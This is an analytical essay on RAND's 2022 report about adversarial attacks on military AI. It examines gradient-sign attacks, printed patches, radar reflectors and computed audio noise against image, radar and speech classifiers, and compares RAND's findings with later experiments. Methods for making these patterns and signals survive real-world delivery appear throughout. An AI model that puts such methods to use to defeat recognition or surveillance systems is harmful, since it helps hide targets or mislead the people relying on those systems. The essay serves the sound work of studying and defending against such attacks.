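# RAND's 2022 report on the feasibility of adversarial attacks against military AI

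## What the report asked and which attacks it considered

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* that adversarial attacks pose less of a threat to the US military than the academic literature suggests. An adversarial attack is an input that somebody has altered, usually by calculation on a neural network, so that the network gets it wrong. For example, a pattern on the roof of a truck might make recognition software miss the truck. The researchers looked at attacks that hide objects in this way and judged them hard to design and deploy outside a laboratory. They added that an enemy with something to hide often has cheaper methods, which often work better.

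Li Ang Zhang, Gavin Hartnett, Jair Aguirre, Andrew Lohn, Inez Khan, Marissa Herron and Caolionn O'Connell wrote the report at RAND, a US nonprofit research organisation, with sponsorship from the Office of the Secretary of Defense. They finished the research in August 2021, and RAND published the report on 12 December 2022 after a security review, so it mostly describes the field as it was in 2021. They wanted to know which attacks a hostile actor could carry out in practice, what knowledge and resources those attacks would require, how well they would work, and whether a system with several kinds of sensor could defeat them.

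### How an attack is computed

An image-recognition network takes in a picture as a list of pixel brightness values. It combines these with its parameters, which are numbers set during training, and outputs a score for each possible label. During training, a loss function measures how wrong the output is, and the training program adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce the loss. An attacker uses the same method but keeps the parameters fixed and changes the picture to increase the loss.

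Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the best-known quick recipe, the fast gradient sign method, which the RAND team later used in one of its own experiments. In the notation of *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), slightly shortened, it is:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇x L(x, y))

Here x is the original picture, y its correct label and x' the altered picture. L(x, y) is the loss, which also depends on the network's parameters, but the notation omits them because the attack does not change them. The gradient ∇x L lists how steeply the loss rises as each pixel value increases slightly. The sign function reduces each entry to its direction, +1 or −1 (or 0 where the gradient is zero). The small number ε sets the size of the step, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by ε in the direction that increases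 the loss. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label t uses L(x, t) instead and subtracts the step, which moves the picture towards being classified as t.

In a famous example, Goodfellow and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda with ε set to 0.007, about the smallest brightness step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record, and the classifier labelled it "gibbon". A person sees no difference between the two pictures. Their explanation is that small changes add up. A simple linear model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and sums the results. The attack shifts that sum by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixel values. A colour picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has three million values, so with ε at 0.007 the sum shifts by 21,000 times m. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

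The recipe requires two things that an enemy army may lack. The attacker needs the network's parameters to compute the gradient exactly, and control over every pixel that reaches the network to apply the result. Most of the RAND argument depends on one or the other of these requirements.

### What the attacker knows, and what the attacker can touch

A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the target model, including its parameters. A black-box attacker has no access to the parameters and, as Zhang and colleagues use the term, does not know the training data or the model's design either. Such an attacker has to train a proxy model and compute the attack on that. The attack is said to transfer if it also fools the target.

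Transfer sounds unlikely but is common. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that networks with different designs, trained on different data, often make the same mistake on the same altered picture. It is also partial. When they computed attacks on one network and tried them on another, the second network got 40.9% of the pictures wrong; in the opposite direction the figure was 19.6%. (One of the two had been through training meant to harden it, which accounts for the lopsidedness.)

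The US standards agency, NIST, uses the term "black-box" a little differently. In its 2025 report, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works but can often send it inputs and read the answers, as any customer of a commercial AI service can. NIST calls attacks with partial knowledge "gray-box". With recent methods, fewer than a thousand queries are typically enough for a black-box attack. However, an army trying to hide a missile launcher presumably cannot submit test photographs to the other side's intelligence system and see the results. RAND's black-box attacker has no query access, so evidence about attackers who do have it does not directly apply.

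An attacker also needs a way to deliver the attack, and an enemy is unlikely to be able to add noise to the pixels inside somebody else's aircraft camera. A more plausible tool is the adversarial patch, a printed or painted pattern computed to make an image-recognition system fail. Brown, Mané and colleagues introduced it in *Adversarial Patch* (2017). They optimised only the patch, pasting it into many different images at random positions, sizes and rotations and adjusting it to raise the average probability of the wrong label. The resulting patch works on scenes the attacker has never seen. In their demonstration, a network labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed sticker beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

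That was a white-box test at tabletop distance. When Brown and colleagues tried the patch on an unrelated phone app, it transferred somewhat, but only when it took up a large part of the picture. Other researchers soon extended patches from classifiers, which give a whole picture one label, to detectors, which also locate each object and are what a military searcher would use.

### The alarm

By 2020 researchers had written thousands of papers on such attacks, and some of the worry had reached policymakers. For example, Marcus Comiter, then a doctoral student in computer science, called the danger "serious, widespread, and already here" in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs. He wrote that a few pieces of tape could make a self-driving car treat a stop sign as a green light, and that an attacker could deceive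 a drone on a reconnaissance mission.

The Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* also has a chapter on the armed forces, which is more carefully argued than the report's opening. Comiter reasoned that armies will lose drones and weapons with AI models on board, and that whoever captures the hardware may get the model. Because military data sets are expensive to make, services will share them, so a single theft would help an enemy against every system trained on the stolen data. An enemy who had worked out an attack would save it for an important occasion, which would make it very hard to notice beforehand.

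*Defending America in the AI Era*, from the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, lists "Adversarial AI" among five AI-related threats that are already in use against the United States or soon will be. Lohn, one of the RAND authors, had raised similar concerns in *Hacking AI* (2020), a primer for policymakers on the security of machine learning. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology introduced the primer with the statement that hackers and adversaries "can easily exploit" machine learning's flaws.

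Zhang and colleagues do not cite Comiter. They say their target is the academic literature and, like Justin Gilmer and others in a 2018 critique, they suspect that many of its threat models (descriptions of what an attacker wants, knows and can do) are contrived. But Comiter had already asked whether the attacks are practical, and he concluded from the history of deepfakes that they are. Making a fake video once took expert knowledge, but after somebody built an app, amateurs were soon doing it on gaming computers. He expected the same to happen with adversarial attacks and thought that packaging the existing tools for general use would be "a weekend project".

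This is a good answer to a doubt about the attacker's skill, but the RAND team's doubts were about what the attacker knows about the target and whether a computed pattern would register on a distant sensor. An app can compute a patch in minutes, but a camera several kilometres away may still be unable to make it out. Comiter mentioned that a camera can lose a pattern's fine detail, so attacks on physical objects may need coarser markings, but he does not return to this when he discusses practicality.

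The two also seem to disagree about whether these weaknesses can be repaired. Comiter held that nobody can patch them, since they come from the way the models learn. Zhang and colleagues wrote that once a defender has found an attack, updating the model against that specific example is often trivial. Comiter is right about the general weakness, and the RAND point holds for attacks the defender has already noticed. When Goodfellow and colleagues retrained a network on attacked pictures with their correct labels, its error rate under the same kind of attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, a large improvement but far from immunity. Defences have a poor record against new attacks. NIST describes a field in which researchers publish defences and others then break them, including thirteen in one study.

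### Blue searches, Red hides

To judge feasibility the authors needed a concrete situation. They imagined one in the near future. Blue, the US side, is looking for a high-value object that belongs to Red, the adversary. On the sponsor's advice Blue has three kinds of sensor:

- cameras, which the report calls electro-optical sensors;
- synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds a detailed image by combining echoes collected as the sensor moves, and works at night;
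- signals intelligence, here intercepted voice messages.

The sensors produce far more data than people can review, so AI systems screen it. Another program combines the detections from the three sources and decides whether the object is there. Because the answer is so important, humans then check every positive detection.

Red knows that Blue relies on AI and tries to cause a false negative, in which the AI misses something that is present. False negatives are especially valuable to Red because humans review only what the AI flags, so no analyst looks at an image if the AI flags nothing in it.

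Red also has to work from outside Blue's systems. It can paint or cover objects, set up reflectors for the radar, or alter its own voice transmissions before Blue records them. The report covers voice rather than other electronic emissions partly because public voice recordings are plentiful and the choice kept the report unclassified.

### What the authors left out, and why

The largest exclusion is digital delivery, which means changing the data inside Blue's own system rather than the scene that the sensor records. Much of the academic literature assumes digital delivery. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that Red would first have to break into Blue's network, and that an intruder with that access could do more destructive things than adjust pixels. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), which cites the RAND report, makes the related argument that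 ordinary cyberattacks on an AI system are often more practical than mathematical ones for someone who already has access.

That is a fair reason for treating digital attacks separately, but it does not make them harmless. A spy inside a network may prefer quiet tampering to destruction, because destruction reveals the intrusion. The report acknowledges that Red could manipulate data subtly while keeping its foothold, and it calls digital attacks a large attack surface, but its conclusion does not cover them.

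Many of the report's experiments nevertheless use digital delivery, often with white-box knowledge, to give Red the best possible conditions. An attack that does badly even then is unlikely to do better in the field, but a successful one may still be impossible for Red to carry out in practice.

The report also leaves out decoys, which Red could use to cause false positives, detections of things that are not there, until Blue's reviewers are overwhelmed and Blue stops using the AI. The authors left this for future work, citing limited resources, limited time and the sponsor's preference. They noted that a wave of decoys would give Blue examples to train on. Still, decoys look like an obvious choice for an enemy who knows that every positive detection takes up Blue's manpower, and the findings about hiding don't show how well decoys would work.

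The report also did not study poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data or the training process so that the finished model has a built-in fault. Comiter had treated poisoning as one of the two main classes of attack. In his military example, an enemy poisons a detector so that it misses certain aircraft.

RAND's team did not test any fielded military system. They trained their own models or used public ones, and they warned that success rates depend on the particular model and attack, of which they had tried only a few combinations. Outsiders have added little evidence on this point. *SABER*, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, aims to build a team that tests battlefield AI by attacking it. DARPA says the programme is needed because nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, so the risks to such systems "remain largely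 unknown". This makes Comiter's confidence harder to justify and, to a lesser extent, RAND's.

### How strong the conclusion is, and what the authors advised

Zhang and colleagues summarize their findings more cautiously on RAND's web page than in the description at the end of the report. On the web page, they write that "many attacks" are operationally infeasible to design and deploy, and that older methods of hiding "can be" less expensive. In the report's description, they write that "such attacks" are infeasible and that the older methods "are" less expensive.

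The body of the report supports the weaker version of its claim, the one with "many", so that is the version to judge it by. The report's recommendations describe hiding attacks as possible in theory but infeasible in most cases, and elsewhere the report allows that attacks on voice-recognition systems could be approaching operational relevance.

The report makes four recommendations to the Department of Defense. The department should assess how exposed its AI models are, considering what an enemy could feasibly do, how much leaked knowledge would help and what the attack would cost. It should also keep up with academic research on attacks, and build robust models with suitable preprocessing and data fusion (combining the outputs of several sensors or models into one judgement). Finally, it should fund support teams that can detect an attack on an AI system and respond quickly.

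The last of these comes from a comparison with the radio and radar contest of the Second World War, in which each side kept defeating the other's devices and the side that noticed and replaced a defeated device sooner had the advantage. For AI, the report estimates that Blue would need days to weeks to develop a countermeasure, hours to install it as a software update and weeks to train personnel. The report could not estimate how long Blue would take to notice the attack, which depends on luck, statistical alerts and how often someone makes a spot check.

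## Computer experiments on attacker knowledge, radar and voice

Zhang and colleagues considered hiding attacks infeasible because they have "high knowledge requirements" and are impractical to deliver. They used small colour photographs to test the knowledge requirements, and simulated radar images and recorded voices to examine some of the delivery problems.

### What ignorance costs the attacker

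The team trained a small image classifier to stand in for Blue's model. They used CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 pictures of ten kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and ships, each 32 by 32 pixels. The classifier labelled 73% of clean pictures correctly. Public models do much better, but the team chose a design that trains quickly because they had to train many networks.

Red then used the fast gradient sign method to alter 10,000 pictures that Blue's model had never seen, and could change every pixel. Red worked from a proxy in every case except the white-box one. When it lacked a piece of information, the rules required it to guess wrong.

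| What Red knows | Fall in accuracy (points) | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the parameters (white-box) | 65 | 8% |
| Training data and network design | 63 | 10% |
| Training data only | 57 | 16% |
| Network design only | 58 | 15% |
| Neither (black-box) | 55 | 18% |

Random guessing among ten kinds of object would score 10%, so even the attacker who knew least left Blue's model not much better than guessing. According to the RAND report, a score at either extreme, 8% or 18%, would be low enough to disrupt Blue.

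This is hard to reconcile with "high knowledge requirements". Red lost 10 of its 65 points when it knew nothing about Blue's model. In note 17, Zhang and colleagues call the advantage from leaked details "minor", and in the main text they conclude that Red can develop effective attacks without knowing Blue's model. The results also give little guidance on which secrets to protect. Knowing only the training data gained Red 2 points and knowing only the design gained it 3, but the difference may well be due to chance, since the report gives no margins of error. Knowing both gained Red 8 points, and knowing the exact parameters as well added only 2 more. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless advise Blue to protect its parameters and training data first.

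The report reasonably defends the experiment as a toy, and suggests that CIFAR-10 pictures are so alike that Red's proxy came out very similar to Blue's model. To imitate two armies with different sensors, the researchers blurred Red's training pictures and repeated the black-box attack, and Blue's accuracy rose only from 18% to 20%. But blurring is a mild difference. A real Red could easily photograph its own vehicles, but it would have to guess at Blue's cameras, viewing angles and labels, and guessing badly could weaken the attack by far more than 2 points. The report also doesn't state how large the pixel changes were, or how the classifier coped with random noise of the same size, so some of the drop in accuracy may have had little to do with the gradient.

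So the experiment doesn't show that attackers need little knowledge to attack military systems. But RAND's claim that they need a lot rests on its judgement about how hard a good proxy is to build, since the one test it ran points the other way. That judgement could also weaken if enemies can reach the models. *AI Model Extraction Attacks* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) warns that an opponent able to query a military model could make a working copy and prepare attacks on it offline.

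The team also tried two defences on CIFAR-10, and both had serious drawbacks. The first, shelved models, is meant for a defender whose model has been stolen. Blue splits its training data into several parts, trains a separate model on each, deploys one and keeps the rest in reserve. If Blue learns of a theft, it swaps in a reserve model, and Red's white-box attack becomes a black-box one. However, a model trained on a third of the data is weaker. Under the same black-box attack, the three part-trained models scored 10–12%, against 18% for a single model trained on everything. A defender without shelved models would have scored 8% under a white-box attack. Blue would therefore use a worse model every day to gain 2 to 4 points after a theft, and only if it noticed the theft. The team recommends shelving only where a white-box attack is very likely.

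The second defence scrambles each picture, for example by shuffling its pixels, in a way that Red cannot easily copy. Attacks were then much less effective, however much Red knew about the model. But this kind of network detects patterns among neighbouring pixels, which shuffling breaks up, and accuracy on clean pictures fell by 20%. The protection also depends on keeping the shuffle secret. If Comiter is right that enemies will capture drones with the models on board, they would presumably capture the shuffling program too.

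### Reflectors on radar images

Paint does little to a radar image, which records how strongly each part of a scene reflects radar pulses. To change the image, Red has to add energy, either by reflecting Blue's pulses or by transmitting its own. Zhang and colleagues studied the corner reflector, three metal plates set at right angles so that a pulse bounces back towards its source. A reflector one foot wide can appear on radar as a target of 500 square metres. Reflectors are cheap and portable, and a few facing different ways cover most viewing angles.

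MSTAR is a public set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle, which two US defence agencies produced in the 1990s. The team used a version with the vehicles pasted into larger scenes and trained a detector to locate and name each vehicle. They scored it by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and measures accuracy at both tasks. The detector scored 57 on clean images. Adding a simulated reflector at the centre of each vehicle lowered the score to 32, while adding reflectors at random places in the scene left it at 57. After the team retrained the detector on vehicles with a reflector at the centre, its score recovered to 56.

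That recovery is their main reason for calling reflectors a poor tactic. The other reason is that a reflector makes a very bright spot on radar, which usually means something manmade. Blue can find these spots with ordinary image processing and send a camera to look. Red could hide a vehicle completely behind large enough reflectors, but they would be hard to move.

Both reasons have weaknesses. The detector was trained to handle one reflector in one position, and the team did not report how it handled reflectors elsewhere on the vehicle. Bright spots are suspicious only while they are rare. Red could scatter cheap reflectors over a wide area and leave Blue with hundreds of spots to check, although the report excludes decoy tactics like this.

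Another problem with using the fall to 32 as evidence about adversarial attacks is that nobody had computed the reflector's position to fool the network. The team did search for the best positions for three reflectors on a few images and found that the reflectors worked best bunched around a single vehicle, but the report gives no score for this arrangement.

Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, have since measured how much it helps an attacker to compute where reflectors should go. They simulated four reflectors, each about a foot across, on and around a vehicle, and searched for positions and angles that would fool a classifier from any direction. With the optimised reflectors, the classifier mislabelled 69.1% of the MSTAR images that it had previously got right. Four reflectors placed at random, but still facing all four ways, fooled it only 7.4% of the time. Eight optimised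 reflectors raised the rate to 82.2%. The attack also transferred to other networks, but unevenly. One proxy produced a 76.9% success rate against a different network, while others did much worse.

These effects are large, but the attacks would not hide a vehicle, because every MSTAR label is a type of vehicle. The classifier might label a tank as a truck, and an analyst would still have a vehicle to examine. Red would benefit mainly if Blue were searching for one particular type.

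Lemeire's team also acknowledges the limits of its simulation. The team added the reflectors' echoes to finished images of the vehicles, which ignores pulses that bounce between reflector and hull, and did not model the shadows that vehicles cast. The attacker has to know the radar's specifications, place each reflector precisely, and realign the set if the vehicle moves. RAND's simulation has a similar weakness. RAND also modelled the reflector for a Ku-band radar, but the MSTAR images come from an X-band radar, and a reflector of that size would appear dimmer at the X-band's longer wavelength.

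The networks may also be unusually easy to fool. In MSTAR, all images of a given vehicle type show the same physical scene from different angles, so a network can learn to recognise the ground instead of the vehicle. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) reports that radar classifiers rely heavily on the background and exploits this reliance to attack them digitally. A military network trained on more varied data might not have this weakness.

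The RAND team set aside the other way of adding energy, which is to transmit it with a jammer. A jammer can put false information anywhere in a radar image and fool people as well as software, so the team saw no sense in using one merely to add noise that fools only the AI. They also noted that such a jammer has to track the radar very accurately.

Two Chinese groups have since given a reason to compute the signal anyway: it can be weaker and harder to notice. In *基于有源干扰机的SAR智能识别对抗方法* (roughly, "an active-jammer method for countering SAR recognition"), Zhou, Zhou and colleagues simulated a jammer and adjusted its signal to do the most damage at low power. They fooled six networks 90.88% of the time on average, and up to 75.57% when the attack had to transfer to a network it wasn't tuned on. But their method tunes the signal by repeatedly querying the network, and the attacker in RAND's report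 cannot query Blue's system.

In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) dimmed ships instead of adding bright spots. The detector's mAP fell from 97.9 to 37.2, and the share of ships it missed rose from 4% to 41%. Dimming is closer to real concealment, and it avoids RAND's objection that bright spots are conspicuous. But they did this digitally, by subtracting a pattern from the pixels of 100 stored images. In the field, a jammer would have to cancel part of the ship's echo as the radar passed, and they only sketch how that might work.

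Nobody seems to have tried these attacks on a flying radar. *SAR目标识别对抗攻击综述*, a Chinese survey from 2024, classed the existing attacks as digital or "pseudo-physical", and Lemeire and colleagues still knew of no complete attack validated in flight. RAND judged that AI recognition adds no weakness to radar that an enemy would exploit in practice, and that judgement still fits what researchers have publicly demonstrated. RAND's supporting argument is now weaker, because simulated attacks have become much better than the one RAND tried and no one has tested the best of them outdoors.

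### Disguising a voice

In the voice experiment, Blue wants software to identify the speaker of an intercepted message and transcribe the words. Red's listener must still be able to understand the altered audio. The experiment excluded encryption because Blue could not read an encrypted message.

Zhang and colleagues used the Carlini-Wagner attack, which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published in 2018. The attack uses a speech-to-text model's parameters to compute faint static that makes the model transcribe a phrase of the attacker's choice. They recorded the words "we plan on retreating" and produced a version that sounded the same but that the software transcribed as "continue forward". Each second of audio took about a minute to compute, which is fast enough for a recorded message but not for a live conversation.

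The researchers compared the Carlini-Wagner attack with three crude methods on recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers. A speaker-identification model named the right person 82% of the time on the original recordings. Its accuracy fell to 75% when they lowered the volume, 70% under the Carlini-Wagner attack, 56% when they added ordinary static and 32% when they reduced the sampling rate, which is the number of sound measurements per second. Cutting the sampling rate by just 10% seriously reduced accuracy, and people could not hear the change.

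From these numbers, the report concluded that adversarial attacks on speech classifiers are less effective than traditional signal manipulation, even for an "omniscient adversary". The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because the researchers computed the attack against a transcription model but scored it on a speaker-identification model. The attacker therefore had full knowledge of a different model from the one being tested. The researchers explained that few trained transcription models were openly available, and that the attack was already known to succeed 100% of the time at its intended task. Both points are fair, but the 12-point drop is still a side effect of an attack designed for another task.

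A fair test would aim the attack at the model that Blue uses to recognise speakers. In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025) did this with four speaker-verification models, which decide whether two recordings come from the same person. When they had full knowledge of the model and delivered the attack digitally, they made all four models accept an impostor every time.

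The crude methods still take less effort, since anyone can lower a sampling rate without knowing anything about Blue's software. But they are easier to counter. The RAND team suggested that Blue train on many sampling rates or convert all audio to the lowest one. When the team plotted statistical features of the recordings, those altered by the three crude methods formed separate clusters that Blue could learn to spot, while the Carlini-Wagner recordings were much harder to pick out. The team thought the Carlini-Wagner attack could be extremely effective at concealment if Red had a way to deliver it.

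In 2021, the main obstacle was delivering the altered audio. When the team played it into a microphone and sent it by radio, the added noise destroyed the effect. But they warned that the field was moving quickly, and pointed to FAKEBOB, an attack that Guangke Chen and colleagues published that year. It needs only queries to a model, and succeeded 34–68% of the time when transferred to other models and 70–100% of the time when played from a loudspeaker to a microphone. The team added that such tests usually take place in a quiet room with the two devices side by side.

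This is still mostly true. Wang and colleagues played their attacks through three loudspeakers to three phones, 30 centimetres apart in a soundproof studio. White-box attacks on one model succeeded every time, but on another the success rate dropped from 100% in digital form to 33.5% over the air. They then trained a network to imitate the distortion from the loudspeaker and phone. Allowing for that distortion when computing the attack raised the success rate to 66.9%. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) cites a similar loss for an earlier attack, from 98% in digital form to 50% over the air.

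Knowledge of the target again mattered less than one might expect. Wang's team also computed attacks on three models at once and tried them on a fourth. These attacks succeeded 57.8–80.8% of the time over the air, and they did better than the white-box attack against the model that had resisted it. As with CIFAR-10, one caveat is that all four models were trained on the same collection of voices. On the other hand, the researchers' task was harder than Red's, because they had to make the software accept one particular person, whereas a speaker in hiding only needs it to fail.

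Transcription software is also vulnerable to attacks played over the air. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports an indoor test with 100 utterances, played through a loudspeaker and recorded by a phone. The software got 7.45% of words wrong for ordinary speech and 78.23% when the speech carried the attack. Other rooms, distances and levels of background noise remain untested.

RAND's warning that voice attacks were approaching operational relevance is better supported now than it was in 2021. The ranking of crude methods above adversarial ones had weak support from the start, and later work gives more reason to doubt it.

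None of these later tests used a radio, but Red's messages would travel by radio. Red could add the computed static electronically instead of using a loudspeaker, but the signal would then have to survive the transmitter, the distance and Blue's receiver. Zhang and colleagues did send clips over a small software-controlled radio. The received audio was so noisy that transcription software failed even on the unaltered recordings, which means Red would not have needed an attack in those conditions.

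## Outdoor tests of printed patches, and the case for combining sensors

Delivery was also the main obstacle when the RAND team tested printed patches outdoors. The team drove a Jeep Wrangler, standing in for Red's high-value object, around a desert property in Kern County, California, while a hired photographer filmed it with a drone from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). Zhang and colleagues cover the test in a few pages. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives a fuller account, and differences between the two accounts affect the conclusion.

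### The Jeep test

The team used Faster R-CNN, a common detector design that picks out regions of an image and labels each one. They took a version trained on everyday photographs and trained separate copies further on three collections of overhead images. xView contains satellite images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground. Cars Overhead With Context contains images taken from aircraft at 15 centimetres per pixel. The third collection is RAND's own set of drone images of a Humvee in the desert. None of the detectors had a category for Jeeps, but in frames without a patch, all three could locate the Jeep most of the time, sometimes under the wrong name.

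Red knew everything about the detectors, and a program refined each patch over as many as 150,000 steps. The team first pasted the patches digitally into test images. These results are for the larger patch, which was 320 pixels wide. Recall is the percentage of real objects that the detector finds.

| Detector's training images | mAP, no patch | mAP, random patch | mAP, computed patch | Recall, no patch | Recall, random patch | Recall, computed patch |
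|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xView | 5 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 7 | 3 |
| Cars Overhead With Context | 45 | 27 | 0 | 62 | 38 | 1 |
| RAND Humvee | 71 | 71 | 2 | 77 | 76 | 73 |

Zhang and colleagues wrote that the digital attacks cut detection rates to nearly zero for all three models. That is true of mAP, their measure, but the Humvee detector still found the Humvee almost as often as before. Its mAP collapsed because it also reported many nonexistent objects on the patch. Recall, the share of real objects found, includes low-confidence detections, so a system that ignores those might still miss the Humvee. The xView result means little because that detector hardly worked even without a patch. For comparison, the xView competition's organisers released a baseline model that scored 22.

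Even the digital attack was poorly suited to hiding things, because a patch covered in false detections would draw one of Blue's analysts to the image. Hartnett and colleagues wrote that fixing such a patch to the Jeep makes no practical sense for concealment, and that they did it to film the patch against many backgrounds. They also laid patches on the ground along the route.

The largest printed patches were four feet square. According to the report, they disrupted the detectors at about 100 feet, where the software drew boxes around two parts of the Jeep instead of one box around the whole. Above that height, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern and the effect stopped. Hartnett and colleagues, however, wrote that they could not find a single frame in which the patches worked as intended. Perhaps they didn't count the split boxes because the Jeep was still detected. But they also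 wrote that the patches caused no errors of either kind, which is hard to reconcile with the report.

Neither publication reports the number of frames in which a printed patch had an effect, so there is no measured success rate, and the 100-foot limit is approximate. Most of the footage was shot at 400 feet, where a patch covers a sixteenth as many pixels as at 100 feet.

To check for simple mistakes, the team photographed the printed patches close up with a phone. The photographs still produced many false detections, so printing had not ruined the patches. Patches pasted digitally into the desert footage also worked. The problem therefore lay in filming the printed patches from a distance, and the team suspected scale. In one digital test, shrinking either the patch or the background image to 89.5% of its size made the attack fail completely.

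The standard remedy for this sensitivity is to randomly resize and rotate the patch, as Brown and colleagues did for their toaster sticker. The RAND team used only resizing, and only on one patch, which did no better than the others. They also tried only one attack method. They did not test ordinary camouflage on the Jeep, so the report's claim that older methods often work better is an untested judgement in the case of cameras.

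### Would a patch need to be as big as a football field?

Zhang and colleagues concluded that Red would plausibly need patches at least the size of football fields, because real surveillance aircraft fly much higher and further away than a hobby drone. Their example was an aircraft at 25,000 feet observing a target 250 kilometres away. Patches that large would suit only targets that rarely move, and Red would have to repaint them whenever Blue discovered them.

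The number of pixels across a patch depends on the lens as well as the distance. It equals the patch's width divided by the width of ground that each pixel covers, which a longer lens reduces. At 30 centimetres per pixel, a vehicle 4.5 metres long is 15 pixels long and a four-foot patch on its roof is 4 pixels wide. At 15 centimetres per pixel, they are 30 and 8 pixels. The patch's size relative to the vehicle is the same at any distance, so a sensor sharp enough to detect the vehicle also records some detail of the patch.

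The football-field comparison may come from the digital patches. Hartnett and colleagues calculated that a patch 160 pixels wide in an xView image would cover 48 by 48 metres of ground, or 2,304 square metres, a little under half of an American football field. The 320-pixel version would be larger than the whole field. At these sizes, a satellite would record every cell of those particular patterns, but a different pattern might work at a much smaller size.

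Still, a patch can easily fail while the vehicle remains visible, because its pattern is much finer than the vehicle's outline. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, give a formula for how much detail is lost:

ρ = R · g / s

Here R is the number of cells across the pattern, g is the width of ground covered by one pixel, s is the width of the printed patch, and ρ is the number of cells across one pixel. For a pattern 160 cells across, printed on four-foot paper and seen at 30 centimetres per pixel, ρ is about 39, so each pixel averages roughly 1,500 coloured cells into one dull colour. The vehicle still appears as a rectangle 15 pixels long, probably with a shadow, and a detector trained on such images can recognise that shape.

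An attacker who knows the sensor's resolution can compute a coarser pattern instead. A pattern only 4 pixels wide probably couldn't fool anything, but that objection is separate from the one about football fields.

### Later tests from above

Another team had already made printed patches work from above 100 feet. For *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), Du, Chen and colleagues put patches of 1.19 by 0.84 metres, smaller than RAND's largest, on the roofs of real cars. They filmed one group from a tenth-floor balcony, about 40 metres up, and another from a drone at 60 metres (nearly 200 feet).

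They also prepared the patches more carefully. Their program penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce and abrupt changes between neighbouring cells, and it randomly varied the patches' size, angle and brightness. The program optimised the patches to lower the detector's confidence that any object was present, which suits an attacker who wants to hide.

At 40 metres, the roof patches cut the detector's average confidence to between 20% and 34% of normal. At 60 metres, average confidence for three cars fell to 21%, 51% and 75% of normal. A car that normally scores 0.9 would therefore score 0.31 or less at 40 metres, well under a typical detection threshold of 0.5. At 60 metres, a reduction to 75% would leave the same car at 0.67, so the detector would still find it.

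These results contradict the 100-foot limit as a general rule, but they come from conditions that favoured the attack. Du and colleagues had full knowledge of the detector and computed each patch using photographs of the same street or car park, taken from the same height as the test. They did not film cars carrying random patterns for comparison. In their digital tests, random patterns lowered confidence by 29% in the street and 51% in the car park, so some of the outdoor effect probably came from covering the roof.

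*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) describes outdoor tests at about 40 and 60 metres with patches of the same dimensions. These results do not appear to be new, because the table that reports them cites Du and colleagues and all eleven figures are identical to the earlier ones. Woo and Lee's own results come from digital tests. Without patches, their detector had an mAP of 56. Patches on the roof reduced it to 6, and strips laid around the car reduced it to 7. Random patterns in the same places reduced it to 20 and 27.

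How much do patches lose on the way from the computer to the street? The answer depends on where they are:

| Patch and scene | Fall in confidence, digital | Fall in confidence, outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Roof, street at 40 m | 71% | 66–80% |
| Strips around the car, street at 40 m | 81% | 25% and 57% |
| Roof, car park at 60 m | 88% | 25%, 49% and 79% |

All these figures are from Du and colleagues, and the two columns use slightly different averages. The roof patch lost almost nothing at 40 metres, but the strips lost a lot. Woo and Lee suggest this is because the strips have to line up with the car, while a roof patch moves with it.

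Shrestha and colleagues ran a separate test, mostly in simulation. They measured the colours that a real printer could produce, designed a decal two metres square within those limits, and tried it on three simulated vehicles that they had not used in designing it. Against one segmentation model, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes, the decal succeeded 69% of the time from 19–30 metres but only 4% of the time from 50–63 metres. It had little effect on four detectors at any height. Two versions of the decal succeeded against them 3–7% of the time, compared with 1–5% for an ordinary decal of the same size, designed without any computation.

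They then printed the decal, stuck it on die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances scaled to match the simulation. In 21 usable pairs of photographs, with and without the decal, the decal never stopped the detector from finding the vehicle. They calculated that the decal's true success rate could be as high as 13.3%, and the simulation had predicted 12.1%. If that prediction were exactly right, 21 straight failures would happen about 7% of the time. The photographs came from only seven camera poses, and if each pose counts as one trial, the upper limit rises to about 35%.

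Neither 2026 study confirms a general gap between digital and physical attacks. One reuses older measurements, in which the gap ranges from zero to very large, and the other is too small to detect a gap. Shrestha and colleagues say two independent studies are consistent with their result, but one is Woo and Lee, whose outdoor numbers came from another team that reported success.

Their simulation does support a different RAND argument, that Red is at a disadvantage because it cannot choose Blue's viewpoint. When they computed a separate printable patch for each of 24 images, it fooled the segmentation model every time. A single decal designed for all vehicles and views succeeded on 42% of the same images. It is much easier to fool a model with a patch made for one known scene, like those in the Australian street and car park, than with one that must work from any viewpoint Blue might have.

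### Once every 3.3 seconds

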